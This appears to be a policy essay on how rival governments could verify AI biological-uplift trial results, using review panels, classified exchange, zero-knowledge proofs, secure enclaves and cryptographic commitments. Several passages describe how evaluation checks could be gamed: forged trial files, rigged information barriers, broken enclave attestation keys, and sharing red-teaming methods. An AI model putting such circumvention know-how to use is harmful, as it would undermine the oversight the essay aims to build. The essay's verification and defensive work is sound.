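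Reviewers could make up for some of this by checking the record against evidence the sponsor controls less. They could watch part of the trial or interview participants, if the volunteers had consented before joining. They could also pick files at random to examine. If a sponsor had forged 10 of 100 participants' files and the panel drew 20, there would be about a 90% chance of drawing at least one forgery. The panel would still have to recognise the forgery, which is easier when the participant is present.

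### A design for two rival states

The OPCW also had a treaty that took years to negotiate, and no pair of AI powers has such a treaty. A panel for uplift trials could be much smaller, but the states would have to set it up before any alarm, because an argument over membership could last longer than the weeks they have to decide.

In one possible version, each side nominates ten experts and strikes out up to four of the other side's names. A random draw then selects three experts from each list. Those six choose three more from other countries, and each government can again reject a limited number. With unlimited vetoes, a state could stop the review by rejecting everyone.

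The panel would review trials on a fixed schedule, for example one for every model above an agreed size, so that a state could not avoid review by never raising an alarm.

The two governments would then fix the questions. A panel free to ask anything could go fishing for trade secrets, while a sponsor free to choose the questions could avoid the awkward ones. Much the same idea underlies Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), where the evaluator tries to verify or disprove specific claims that the developer has made. For an uplift trial the list might look like this:

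| Question for the panel | What it would read |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers fix the tasks and the pass mark before the trial began, and keep to them? | Protocol and registered plan |
| Do the successes in the data match what participants did? | Randomly chosen notebooks; interviews |
| Did the control group stay away from AI models? | Internet logs; interviews |
| Did the testers meet the agreed standard for elicitation? | Model settings and transcripts |
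| Do the data show that the model reached the threshold, show that it did not, or leave the matter open? | Raw data and analysis |

Panel members would read the record in a secure room on the sponsor's territory. They could not bring phones or take copies, and they would leave their notes behind. The sponsor would supply translators, but each side would also send members who could read the transcripts themselves, which for a Chinese trial would be in Chinese. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection, which one member state can demand of another, lasts at most 84 hours unless the parties agree to extend it. A panel examining a 150-person trial would need longer, perhaps two weeks.

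The panel would then publish a signed statement, called an attestation. The governments would agree on its wording in advance and limit the answer to each question to "yes", "no" or "could not tell". This would avoid the disputes over redactions that have troubled reviewers at American companies, because both governments would have cleared every possible sentence before anyone knew the result. It would also prevent a missing model name from hinting at an alarming finding. However, the panel could not use the attestation to report something nobody had foreseen, so its members would need a confidential annex for the two governments.

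The panel would publish how many members of each group voted for each answer. Suppose an American sponsor reports a crossing that would oblige China to stop training, and all three Chinese nominees vote that the data support it. Those votes would be about the best evidence Chinese leaders could get. The votes would be just as useful if the sponsor reported no crossing and the Chinese nominees agreed, though they might have hoped to see American training halted.

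A government could also tell its nominees to dissent regardless of what they found. The other members' votes would still be some evidence, and a habitual dissenter would have to give reasons from a list agreed in advance, which would let the others check those reasons against the record. But if each side's nominees always voted as their governments wished, only the three outsiders' votes would be informative. The outsiders' credibility would depend a good deal on who employed them and where the panel met.

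### Who could host it

Singapore has the strongest practical case for serving as the third party. It has an AI safety institute, belongs to the international testing network and has an OPCW-designated laboratory. Many of its scientists work in both English and Chinese. In 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from American and Chinese institutions worked on shared priorities for AI safety. Beijing might object to Singapore's defence ties with Washington and its membership of a network that does not include China, though China has dealt with Singapore comfortably on many other matters.

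Switzerland has the Spiez laboratory, strong universities and long experience of hosting disarmament talks in Geneva. It is not on the testing network's list, which makes it a little more neutral but probably less practised at testing models. Its neutrality has limits, since it joined the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022. China would hesitate to leave a sensitive review there if it thought Switzerland might join sanctions against China too.

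A UN body would probably suit China, which has long favoured a central role for the UN in governing AI. The United States, which left the World Health Organization in January 2026, would be hard to persuade. Existing international bodies also lack the competence to do the review. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support office in Geneva and no inspectors. The OPCW has suitable working practices, but its mandate covers toxic chemicals, and its laboratories don't run trials with people or test AI models.

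Singapore seems the most likely host for a secretariat. Reviewers would come from several countries, and the record would stay on the sponsor's territory. The choice of host matters less than the choice of reviewers, because the secretariat would handle schedules, draws and signatures and would never need to hold the record.

### Nobody is both expert and neutral

A fair criticism is that the people who understand uplift trials best work for, or with, the organisations that would be under review. SecureBio, for example, helped develop several of the automated biology tests that Anthropic uses, according to *SecureBio*, an online profile of the organisation. SecureBio is now reviewing Anthropic's account of biological risk. A Swiss statistician would have no such ties but might not notice that testers had used an AI model badly.

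The objection is weaker than it looks, because no single person has to be both. Reviewing a trial takes several kinds of expertise, most of them common. Thousands of statisticians can tell whether 4 successes out of 50 support a claim of doubling. Experienced laboratory scientists in dozens of countries can read a novice's notebook and see whether the cells grew. These parts can go to people with no stake in the AI race.

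Elicitation is the hard part to review, because the people best able to tell whether testers got the most out of a model mostly work for its developer, for that developer's competitors or for the few groups with regular access to such models. An American and a Chinese expert together may judge this better than one neutral expert. They have opposite reasons to find fault with a trial, so if both accept that the testers made a serious effort, the panel can rely on that more than on a neutral expert's guess. International arbitration often works similarly, with each party naming one arbitrator and a third, independent one in the chair.

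This arrangement shows an expert from the rival's AI industry the sponsor's best methods for getting dangerous work out of a model. He would remember what he saw even if the sponsor took his notes. The sponsor could withhold the transcripts and show him only the settings and a summary of the testers' effort, but then he could vouch for less.

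## Classified sharing between national AI institutes

Governments could also pass the trial record to each other in secret. The rival's own experts would read it, so the two sides wouldn't need to agree on a reviewer. Those experts could see far more than a summary, because a record that stays inside two governments doesn't reach the terrorists and lone attackers developers mainly worry about. States already exchange secrets about weapons and terrorist plots this way, though nearly always with allies.

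### How governments share secrets

Most classified exchange takes place under a security agreement. Britain and the United States have had a general one since 1961. In such an agreement the two sides match up their levels of secrecy, so that a document one marks "secret" gets equivalent protection from the other. Each promises to show the other's documents only to people who have passed security checks and need them for their work, to use them only for the agreed purpose and to report any loss.

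The state that produced the information keeps control of it after sharing it. If the United States sends Britain a trial record, Britain can't forward it to Australia, or to a British company, until the United States agrees. This rule, called originator control, makes states more willing to share. But in a conditional halt, it would stop Chinese officials who had read an American record from showing it to the Chinese companies they were about to order to stop training.

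The sender often prepares a sanitised version, which leaves out the most sensitive details so that more people can read it. Parts of a trial record would suit this well. The Active Site recount depended on knowing which materials each participant had used. A sponsor could replace each material's name with a code letter and list the combinations that work. A foreign reader could still identify the 27 people who had used a combination that could not work, without learning what the materials were. However, the reader would have to trust the list, which a dishonest sponsor could falsify.

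A government may let people read its most sensitive papers but not copy them. In 2016 German members of parliament could read the draft US-EU trade agreement in a supervised room at the economy ministry, without their phones. A reader leaves such a room with only what he can remember, which might be every important number in a table of results but only the gist of a long transcript.

Officials with security clearance use these procedures every day. In 2012, American officials could not build a need-to-know scheme for the bird flu papers in time. A government that had the procedures in place before an alarm would avoid that problem.

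### The institutes and their network

National AI institutes are the bodies most likely to exchange trial records, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded. Its chemical and biological team, which includes virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists, studies how models could help with misuse and how well safeguards prevent it. The team aims to inform decisions by governments and developers. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI's government backing at £360 million, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would receive about $10 million in 2026. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April, AISI was the only non-American government body that got to test it, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

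Both belong to the international testing network, which China has not joined. In a 2024 pilot exercise, the network used software from Britain and Singapore to test an openly available model's academic knowledge, tendency to invent answers and performance in different languages. Exercises like this teach institutes to measure the same thing in the same way, but don't require them to share secrets.

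News Times lists China among the countries that have formed similar institutes. The Chinese body, founded in 2025, is a coalition of existing research organisations, including Tsinghua University. Universities and think tanks are good partners for scientific talks, but Beijing would have to decide which of them, or which ministry, could hold a foreign government's secrets.

The network has published advice on what evaluators should disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written at Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends as much openness as possible by default, whereas the Frontier Model Forum puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. The paper distinguishes three audiences, which are similar to the Forum's tiers. It says evaluators may share dangerous biological test questions with vetted recipients who need them for legitimate purposes. Everyone else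 should get an account of how the questions were made and checked, perhaps with invented examples.

The advice would help a rival in one respect, because it calls for a confidence interval on almost every result. But it suggests governments, including the network's members, as recipients for the most sensitive findings, such as ways to defeat a model's safeguards, so it does not settle what a member should do with a request from Beijing.

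### What Britain and the United States exchange on biology

The US and UK institutes' formal relationship began in April 2024, when their governments signed a memorandum to develop tests for advanced models together, as The Star's *US, Britain announce partnership on AI safety, testing* (2024) reports. They planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model and considered exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. In December 2024 the institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 that included biological capabilities. The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 renewed the partnership. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) lists staff exchanges, sharing of best practices in measurement, and work to improve understanding of the most advanced models.

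Biology has a separate channel. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a July progress report, records memorandums with the United States and Japan that cover countering biological threats. It also sets out plans to cooperate more closely with international partners and to develop classified data sharing within the Biothreats Radar, a system that tracks outbreaks for 14 British departments and agencies.

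In these documents, the United Kingdom and the United States agree to work together on AI testing and biological threats, but they do not specifically commit to exchanging records of uplift trials. Such memorandums are normally statements of intent without legal force. A classified record would more likely move under the older security agreement, and outsiders might not hear of it for decades. A-Team Insight reported that the governments modelled the 2024 partnership on the one between their signals intelligence agencies, GCHQ and the National Security Agency. Those agencies cooperate under a 1946 agreement whose text they released only in 2010.

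A government may not be free to share trial records, even with a close ally. Anthropic ran the trials described in its system cards, so it holds the transcripts and scores. The institutes depend largely on developers' cooperation, and American officials can be prosecuted for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The originator whose permission is needed may therefore be a company. The British government plans to consider options for legislation on AI-enabled biological risks, which might eventually give it firmer powers.

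### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

A new British organisation may soon hold results of its own. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to another £200 million, in credits and model access rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The announcement does not mention uplift trials or rules for publishing results.

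Still, the lab is unlikely to publish everything it learns. It will have access to some of the companies' most capable models and will work alongside the government's defence laboratory, Dstl. People who build a warning system for AI-assisted attacks need some idea of what AI lets an attacker do. The Hindustan Times describes the lab's second objective as ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. If its researchers ever measure that help directly, they will have the usual reasons to keep the details secret.

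Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that Britain is trying to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring AI. Britain trails the United States and China in building advanced models, so it gains less than either would from a false alarm that slowed the other. But a Chinese official would notice that Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and that two American companies may contribute twice as much to the lab as the British government does. Beijing would therefore find a British result more convincing if it embarrassed those companies.

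### When the reader is a rival

Rival states sometimes share sanitised secrets. In December 2017 Vladimir Putin thanked President Trump for a CIA tip that helped Russia stop a planned attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024 American officials warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as provocative, and a few days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. Russia's leadership disparaged this accurate warning even though police can easily follow up a tip about a plot in their own country. Acting on an alarming trial result would be harder, because a rival would lose months of training.

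*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses the risks of cooperation between states such as the United States and China in four areas of AI safety: methods of verifying claims, shared protocols, shared infrastructure such as testing software, and evaluations. The researchers judge verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't think rivals should avoid the harder areas. They count human uplift studies as evaluations. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a risky exchange could still be worthwhile if it prevented something worse.

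They weigh the same four risks in each area. Applied to a trial record, these come out very unevenly:

| Risk | How sharing a trial record could cause it | Most exposed part |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI abilities advance everywhere | Barely, since a trial measures a model without improving it | Elicitation methods, to a small extent |
| The rival's AI gains on the sponsor's | The rival copies techniques that get better work out of a model, or uses the test as a target to build towards | Model settings, transcripts, tasks |
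| The sponsor exposes other national secrets | The rival learns which attacks the sponsor's experts fear most | Full threat model |
| The rival uses its access to do damage | Hardly at all if it only reads files; much more if it tests the sponsor's model on the sponsor's computers | Access to the model itself |

Sharing elicitation methods carries the most serious risk of helping the rival catch up. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' scores on many tasks. That makes it useful to testers, and developers have since built it into some of their models. An American sponsor that shared its elicitation methods to prove that it had tried hard might also give China a way to improve its models.

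Treasury Secretary Bessent's November statement anticipated an exchange of "best practices" for testing, which suggests that the two governments would share methods before results. That order may be less cautious than it sounds, because some methods are much more sensitive than the results. A working way around a model's safeguards would help an attacker far more than knowing that a trial found a ratio of 2.

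In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed that government experts exchange the best ways to red-team models for biological and chemical weapons risks, citing American and Soviet cooperation on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques. But the best red-teaming methods are also instructions for misuse. The governments could instead exchange standards for testers' effort, such as a minimum number of hours.

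The United States might still gain by sharing some testing methods. MacCarthy and Schonander mention an evaluation that found the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making biological weapons, and better Chinese testing would protect Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar decision in the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

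### A graded exchange

The governments could begin with material that is safe to share and move on only while each keeps its side of the bargain.

The institutes would first agree on definitions of terms such as "novice." If the threshold is a doubled success rate and half of the novices succeed unaided, the model would have to make every participant succeed to cross it. A state could therefore avoid crossing the threshold by recruiting people with more experience. Nothing at this stage is secret, but the talks would not be purely technical. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests.

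The next stage would cover the methods that protect a trial against error: how to allocate participants, how to keep the control group away from chatbots, when to register the pass mark and how to calculate the interval. Much of this comes from medicine, so both countries already know it. Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols a fairly safe area because writing down shared knowledge gives neither side a new capability.

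After that, for every model above an agreed size, each government would send the other its headline numbers on a fixed timetable. These would include the number of participants and successes in each group and the interval, so that the recipient could redo the calculation. The figures would need protection because they reveal something about how strong an unreleased model is, but they contain no instructions.

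Sharing numbers regularly would also give the sponsor a track record. Suppose the rival thinks the sponsor is equally likely to be careful or self-serving. A careful sponsor raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless models and a self-serving one for 50%, and either would catch 95% of the models that have crossed the threshold. If the rival starts out 20% sure that a new model has crossed, an alarm makes it 46% sure. Suppose instead that the sponsor has already reported "not crossed" for three models, and the rival tested them after release and agreed. A careful sponsor has about an 86% chance of getting through three harmless models without a false alarm, and a self-serving one about 13%. The rival should then be about 87% sure that the sponsor is careful, and an alarm for the next model would make it 69% sure that the model has crossed.

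This calculation makes a patient liar look too trustworthy, because a sponsor could report honestly for years and save its one false alarm for when it was about to lose its lead. A good record is better evidence of competence than of honesty under pressure, so the rival would still want to examine the evidence behind the number when an alarm came.

The last stage would be a supervised reading. Experts from the rival's institute would visit the sponsor's and read participants' notebooks and transcripts in a secure room. They would have to work from a sample, because in a trial as long as Active Site's, 77 people in the model group could each fill 39 days of notes. If each day's notes took ten minutes to read, five readers working eight hours a day would need more than twelve days to read them all, but only two and a half to read those of 15 people. The rival should choose the participants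 from the anonymised table at short notice, so that the sponsor can't tidy a few files in advance.

The two sides would agree beforehand on how much detail the files show. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, offers a precedent. Bucknall and colleagues note that the aircraft carry only certified sensors of a set resolution and that the host can inspect them before the flight. A trial record could similarly limit detail by using code letters for materials and tasks. Readers could still tell whether participants succeeded and whether the model's advice helped, but they couldn't judge whether the tasks were a fair substitute for dangerous work. To allow that judgment, the sponsor might show one or two readers the uncoded tasks.

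Unlike members of an international panel, the rival institute's readers could tell their leaders everything they thought, including doubts that wouldn't fit an agreed wording. But a government that didn't want to halt could claim that the record had failed to convince its readers, and no outside party would have seen the record. The agreement could require the rival to list its objections in writing so that the sponsor could answer them or offer more files.

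### Law, politics and evidence that nobody else can see

The United States and China have no general security agreement. American officials cannot hand a classified record to a foreign government without authorisation, and Chinese scientists would have to consider their country's broad laws on state secrets and espionage before explaining a notebook to an American. Legislators can also restrict much less sensitive cooperation. Since 2011, for example, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special approval.

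The executive branches made many of these rules and can make exceptions to them. The American president has wide authority to release classified information, as the warnings to Russia show. Much of the graded exchange would not need to involve classified material, and companies could consent to a foreign reading before their trials began. A funding ban from Congress would be harder to get around, because it could stop even the talks about definitions.

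Opponents in Washington could accuse the government of showing China how to make biological weapons, and the accusation would be much easier to understand than the reply. American restrictions on AI chips and a scandal at the chip company Nvidia involving an alleged Chinese spy were already straining US-China relations in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve discussions of AI, but considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

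Governments could reduce the political risk by announcing the exchange and publishing its rules while keeping its contents secret. An exchange revealed by a leak would look far worse. If the institutes exchanged definitions and protocols first, both leaders would also have something to defend in public before any trial records were shared.

If two governments called a halt based on secret evidence, companies, voters and other countries would still have to take them at their word. Many people remember that in 2003 the United States presented secret intelligence about Iraqi weapons to the United Nations, and that inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Countries with their own AI developers, such as France, would have good reason to ask for more evidence before joining the halt.

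A joint statement by rivals would be better evidence than one government's claim. If China read an American record and agreed to stop training, outsiders would know that a government with a strong motive to find fault had not found enough to reject the record. Earlier this year Britain and four other European countries jointly concluded that Russia had poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a toxin, and Britain took the finding to the chemical and biological weapons treaty bodies. Those five countries were allies, so their agreement was less striking than agreement between the United States and China would be.

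The governments could also publish part of what they exchanged. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia sent each other detailed data on their long-range nuclear forces twice a year, while the public saw the totals. Those totals gave outsiders a rough check on both countries until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. For an uplift trial, the governments could publish the counts and the rival's signed acceptance of them.

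Agreement between the two leading states is less reassuring when they report that a model has not crossed the threshold. Both may want to keep training models, and if they keep the results between themselves, each can overlook weaknesses in the other's trial. The rival's experts would have no more reason than the sponsor to look hard for what the testers missed. Other countries could reasonably ask for a sanitised record of every trial, including the reassuring ones, since an epidemic would reach them too.

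## Checking a hidden record with cryptography and secure hardware

In a supervised reading, foreign experts still see the dangerous material and remember some of it. Some cryptographers and arms control researchers think a rival could check a claim without anyone on its side seeing the secrets behind it. In their designs, both sides first examine a machine or mathematical procedure, which then processes the sensitive data and reveals to the rival only whether the claim is true. If this worked for uplift trials, a sponsor could satisfy a doubtful rival without creating an information hazard, and the two governments would not have to agree on a reviewer. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem of checking claims without seeing secrets since the 1990s.

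### Warheads behind an information barrier

An inspector who has to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead can't look inside, because he would learn how the warhead works. A detailed reading from a radiation detector outside the container would also reveal the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the full reading, compares it with agreed limits and shows the inspector only a green or a red light.

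The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that its light reflects a real measurement. The inspector's task is difficult because the host usually keeps the device between visits. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes how an inspector could steal secret data and how a host could rig the device so that harmless objects pass as warheads.

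The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the group first looked for a measurement method that could not pick up secrets. It found none, so it settled on information barriers that would check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed minimum.

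The group decided not to verify that the items were really warheads or warhead parts, which would have raised much greater security concerns. By late 2001 the two countries were close to a model agreement, but the new Bush and Putin administrations gave the project little support, and it ended the next year. The working group reported no technical obstacle, and Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as a basis for future ones.

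A similar barrier could easily check a narrow claim about a trial, such as that the sealed scores show at least 15 successes in the model group. Whether the trial was an honest measure of danger is more like the question the Trilateral group set aside. Fixed limits also help a cheat. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in their 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, that once the limits are set, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected.

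### Proving a match without measuring the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a check that never recorded the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s.

Glaser and his co-authors explain it with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, pouring the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If the buckets in every pair match, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob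 counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number. Bob learns almost nothing about what that number was, because he never knew how many marbles the last two buckets held beforehand.

If Alice's bags actually held 50 and 60 marbles, she could hide the difference by putting ten extra marbles in one bucket of one pair. She would go undetected only if Bob left that pair until last, a one in ten chance. If they played twice with new buckets, her chance would fall to one in a hundred.

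In the warhead version, detectors replace the buckets. The host secretly loads two sets of detectors with the same random numbers, and the inspector uses one set on a reference warhead and the other on the item under test. Each detector counts from 0 to 7 and then returns to 0, so one that starts at 5 and receives 4 more counts will read 1. Since the inspector doesn't know the starting number, he can't learn anything from that reading alone. If the items are the same, the two sets of readings agree apart from a little noise.

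In the version that Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented, the inspector chooses at random which set goes on which item. His confidence is 50% after one round and 95% after five. The team's *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), showed by calculation that the method could detect missing material while revealing nothing else. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later compared objects this way without revealing sensitive information, as Cosmos reported in *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

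Zero-knowledge warhead verification needs a reference warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. There is no agreed example of an alarming uplift trial to compare a new one with. The method's mathematics is more useful here than its detectors. Glaser and colleagues note that any mathematical proof can be converted into a zero-knowledge one, so a sponsor could in principle prove that a sealed table of scores gives a ratio above 2 without revealing the scores. The sponsor could not prove this way that the scores describe what happened in the laboratory, because that isn't a mathematical statement.

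### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs approved code on data the computer's operator cannot read, and certifies what it ran. Chipmakers developed enclaves largely for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and worry that the company might look at their data or run a different program from the one they asked for.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip and publishes a certificate, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.

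The chip also computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each layer of software as it loads. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the software, and even a tiny change produces a different string. The chip puts the fingerprints in a signed report called an attestation. A customer compares them with the fingerprints of the software he expects and sends his data only if they all match.

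A matching fingerprint shows that the enclave is running a particular program, but that program could still copy the customer's data and send it elsewhere. The customer therefore needs a program whose code he can read. Ideally, he can also rebuild it from that code and get the same fingerprint.

Two organisations that distrust each other can share an enclave if both check the attestation first. In a double-blind evaluation, one of them brings a secret AI model and the other brings secret test questions. The procedure runs like this:

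1. The model's owner prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code for scoring the answers.
2. One of them starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each side requests the attestation and checks it.
4. If necessary, each side provides a mock version of its secret, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
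5. Each side sends its real files and code to the enclave in encrypted form. It may black out parts of the code if an automatic check confirms that those parts use only approved operations, which cannot send data out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side, or both, the parties agreed on. It then shuts down.

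A Chinese institute could use this procedure to test an American model on its own secret biology questions without ever holding a copy of the model. The American developer couldn't train its next model on the questions.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for the secret model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the secret questions. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in place. Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code but not its dataset.

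In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues break down a call from their own project, on which the partners wrote, approved and ran a computation. The call lasted 28 minutes and 3 seconds, and the partners spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds of it waiting for the computers. They spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were friendly and had nothing to hide. Two rival governments would take far longer, so they would need to approve the code before any alarm.

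The pilots that Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August used real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on benchmark prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons had held in reserve, so no model had ever processed them. The prompts covered topics such as biological and chemical hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

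Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Google's model relied on some private software, so AVERI could not inspect all the code but agreed to proceed. Outsiders can't reproduce the fingerprint of part of the system software by rebuilding it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud. These compromises were reasonable between partners, but a Chinese evaluator would have to trust Google for the attestation, which is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

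The design also assumes that the cloud company and the chipmaker won't conspire against the user. In the Gemini tests, the cloud company was Google, and the chips came from Intel and Nvidia. All three are American, and Beijing would assume that Washington could pressure any of them. If China tested its own model on Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre, American officials would have the same objection.

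A biological test would also need stricter rules about what leaves the enclave. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Doing the same in a test between states would give the rival unfiltered answers to dangerous questions. A program inside the enclave would have to grade the answers and release only a score, so the two governments would also have to agree on that program.

### When the attacker is a state

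A state that hosts an enclave on its own territory could take the computer apart at leisure, whereas companies can usually assume that nobody will do this to their cloud provider's computers. In October 2025 SecurityWeek reported that academic researchers with physical access to a machine had broken the protection of several leading enclave technologies, including the protection of the keys used for attestation. With such a key, a host could forge the certificate that the other side relies on to know what the enclave ran.

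Researchers on AI arms control had expected this kind of trouble. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought basic enclave testing would be available soon, but that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six possible layers of verification and judge that the chip-based ones can probably be bypassed until substantial further research is done.

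Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip. The device would erase its secret keys if someone tried to open the case. They propose relying on hardware because a third party that all the major powers would trust is difficult to find. But the powers would still have to agree on who makes the cases and who watches the factory, and Petrie and colleagues admit that early versions might have to compromise on security.

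A simpler remedy is to stop either side from being alone with the machine. Baker and colleagues suggest building small computing clusters that both parties can physically secure. Evaluating a finished model once takes far less hardware than training it, so this is easier for a trial than for most of the AI rules they have in mind. But the largest models still need many chips working together, and the Gemini tests used one AI chip.

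#### Running part of the work again

Verification researchers also discuss partial re-running, in which a data centre's operator declares what its chips have computed and a verifier repeats a random selection of that work to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart say this needs a data centre that all the parties trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest state could design code and data to pass the check, and that researchers still have to develop tests to catch this.

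A version of this would suit the transcripts of an uplift trial. The sponsor would load the model and settings it says it used into an enclave, then feed the model a sample of the participants' questions. If the replies matched those in the transcripts, the rival would know that participants had been using that model. A mismatch could expose a sponsor that had secretly given them a weaker one. The settings would have to include the random numbers the model used to choose its words, because otherwise an honest rerun could give different replies. Even then, differences in hardware can change a few words, so the parties would need to agree on how close a match had to be.

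### What carries over to a trial with people

Double-blind evaluation works best for tests that involve only the model. An uplift trial also measures what people, such as 153 novices in a laboratory, do with the model's advice, and a chip cannot run that part of the test. A rival could use a double-blind test to find out whether a sponsor's model does well on biology questions, which would make an alarm more or less plausible. The test would not show that the model doubles a novice's success rate, because beginners can fail to follow good advice.

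However, the sponsor could load the trial's raw data, notebooks and transcripts into an enclave, where a program that both sides had approved could recompute the success rates and check that the pass mark matched the plan. The program would report only the answers, so the rival's statisticians would benefit from the whole record without the sponsor having to release it.

Enough answers can together reveal what is in the hidden record. A single "yes" or "no" reveals very little, but 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from about a million. The parties would have to fix the questions and their number in advance.

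Such a program also repeats mistakes in the data it reads. It would have repeated Active Site's miscount of correct choices, because the data recorded which materials participants had ordered, not which they had used. A program that read the notebooks could catch the error, but it would probably have to be an AI model, and each government would distrust the other's model. Scher and Thiergart list a mutually trusted AI evaluator as a possible tool but say it depends on favourable developments in the technology. A more modest option is to use an openly available model that both sides have tested, and send doubtful files to human readers.

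### Sealing the record before the result is known

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file, published early so that others can detect later changes to it. Commitments need no special chips or shared data centre, and a sponsor could start using them immediately.

Before the trial begins, the sponsor would compute separate fingerprints of the protocol, the tasks, the pass mark, the analysis plan, the model and its settings, and send them to the rival. At the end of each day, it would do the same for each participant's transcripts and notebook. A common type of fingerprint is 64 characters long, so a day's fingerprints for 153 people total fewer than 10,000 characters. The rival can't reconstruct a file from its fingerprint, so it learns almost nothing until the sponsor lets it inspect the file. The rival then recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the one it already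 holds.

If a file contains only the word "success" or "failure", the rival can compute the fingerprints of both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, the sponsor adds a long random number to each file before computing the fingerprint, and reveals the number only when it opens the file.

Daily commitments stop the sponsor from rewriting the notebooks after it sees the final count, or from moving the pass mark without the rival finding out. Active Site's registered plan was a public equivalent, but a sponsor state might not want to publish its tasks or even admit that it was running a trial.

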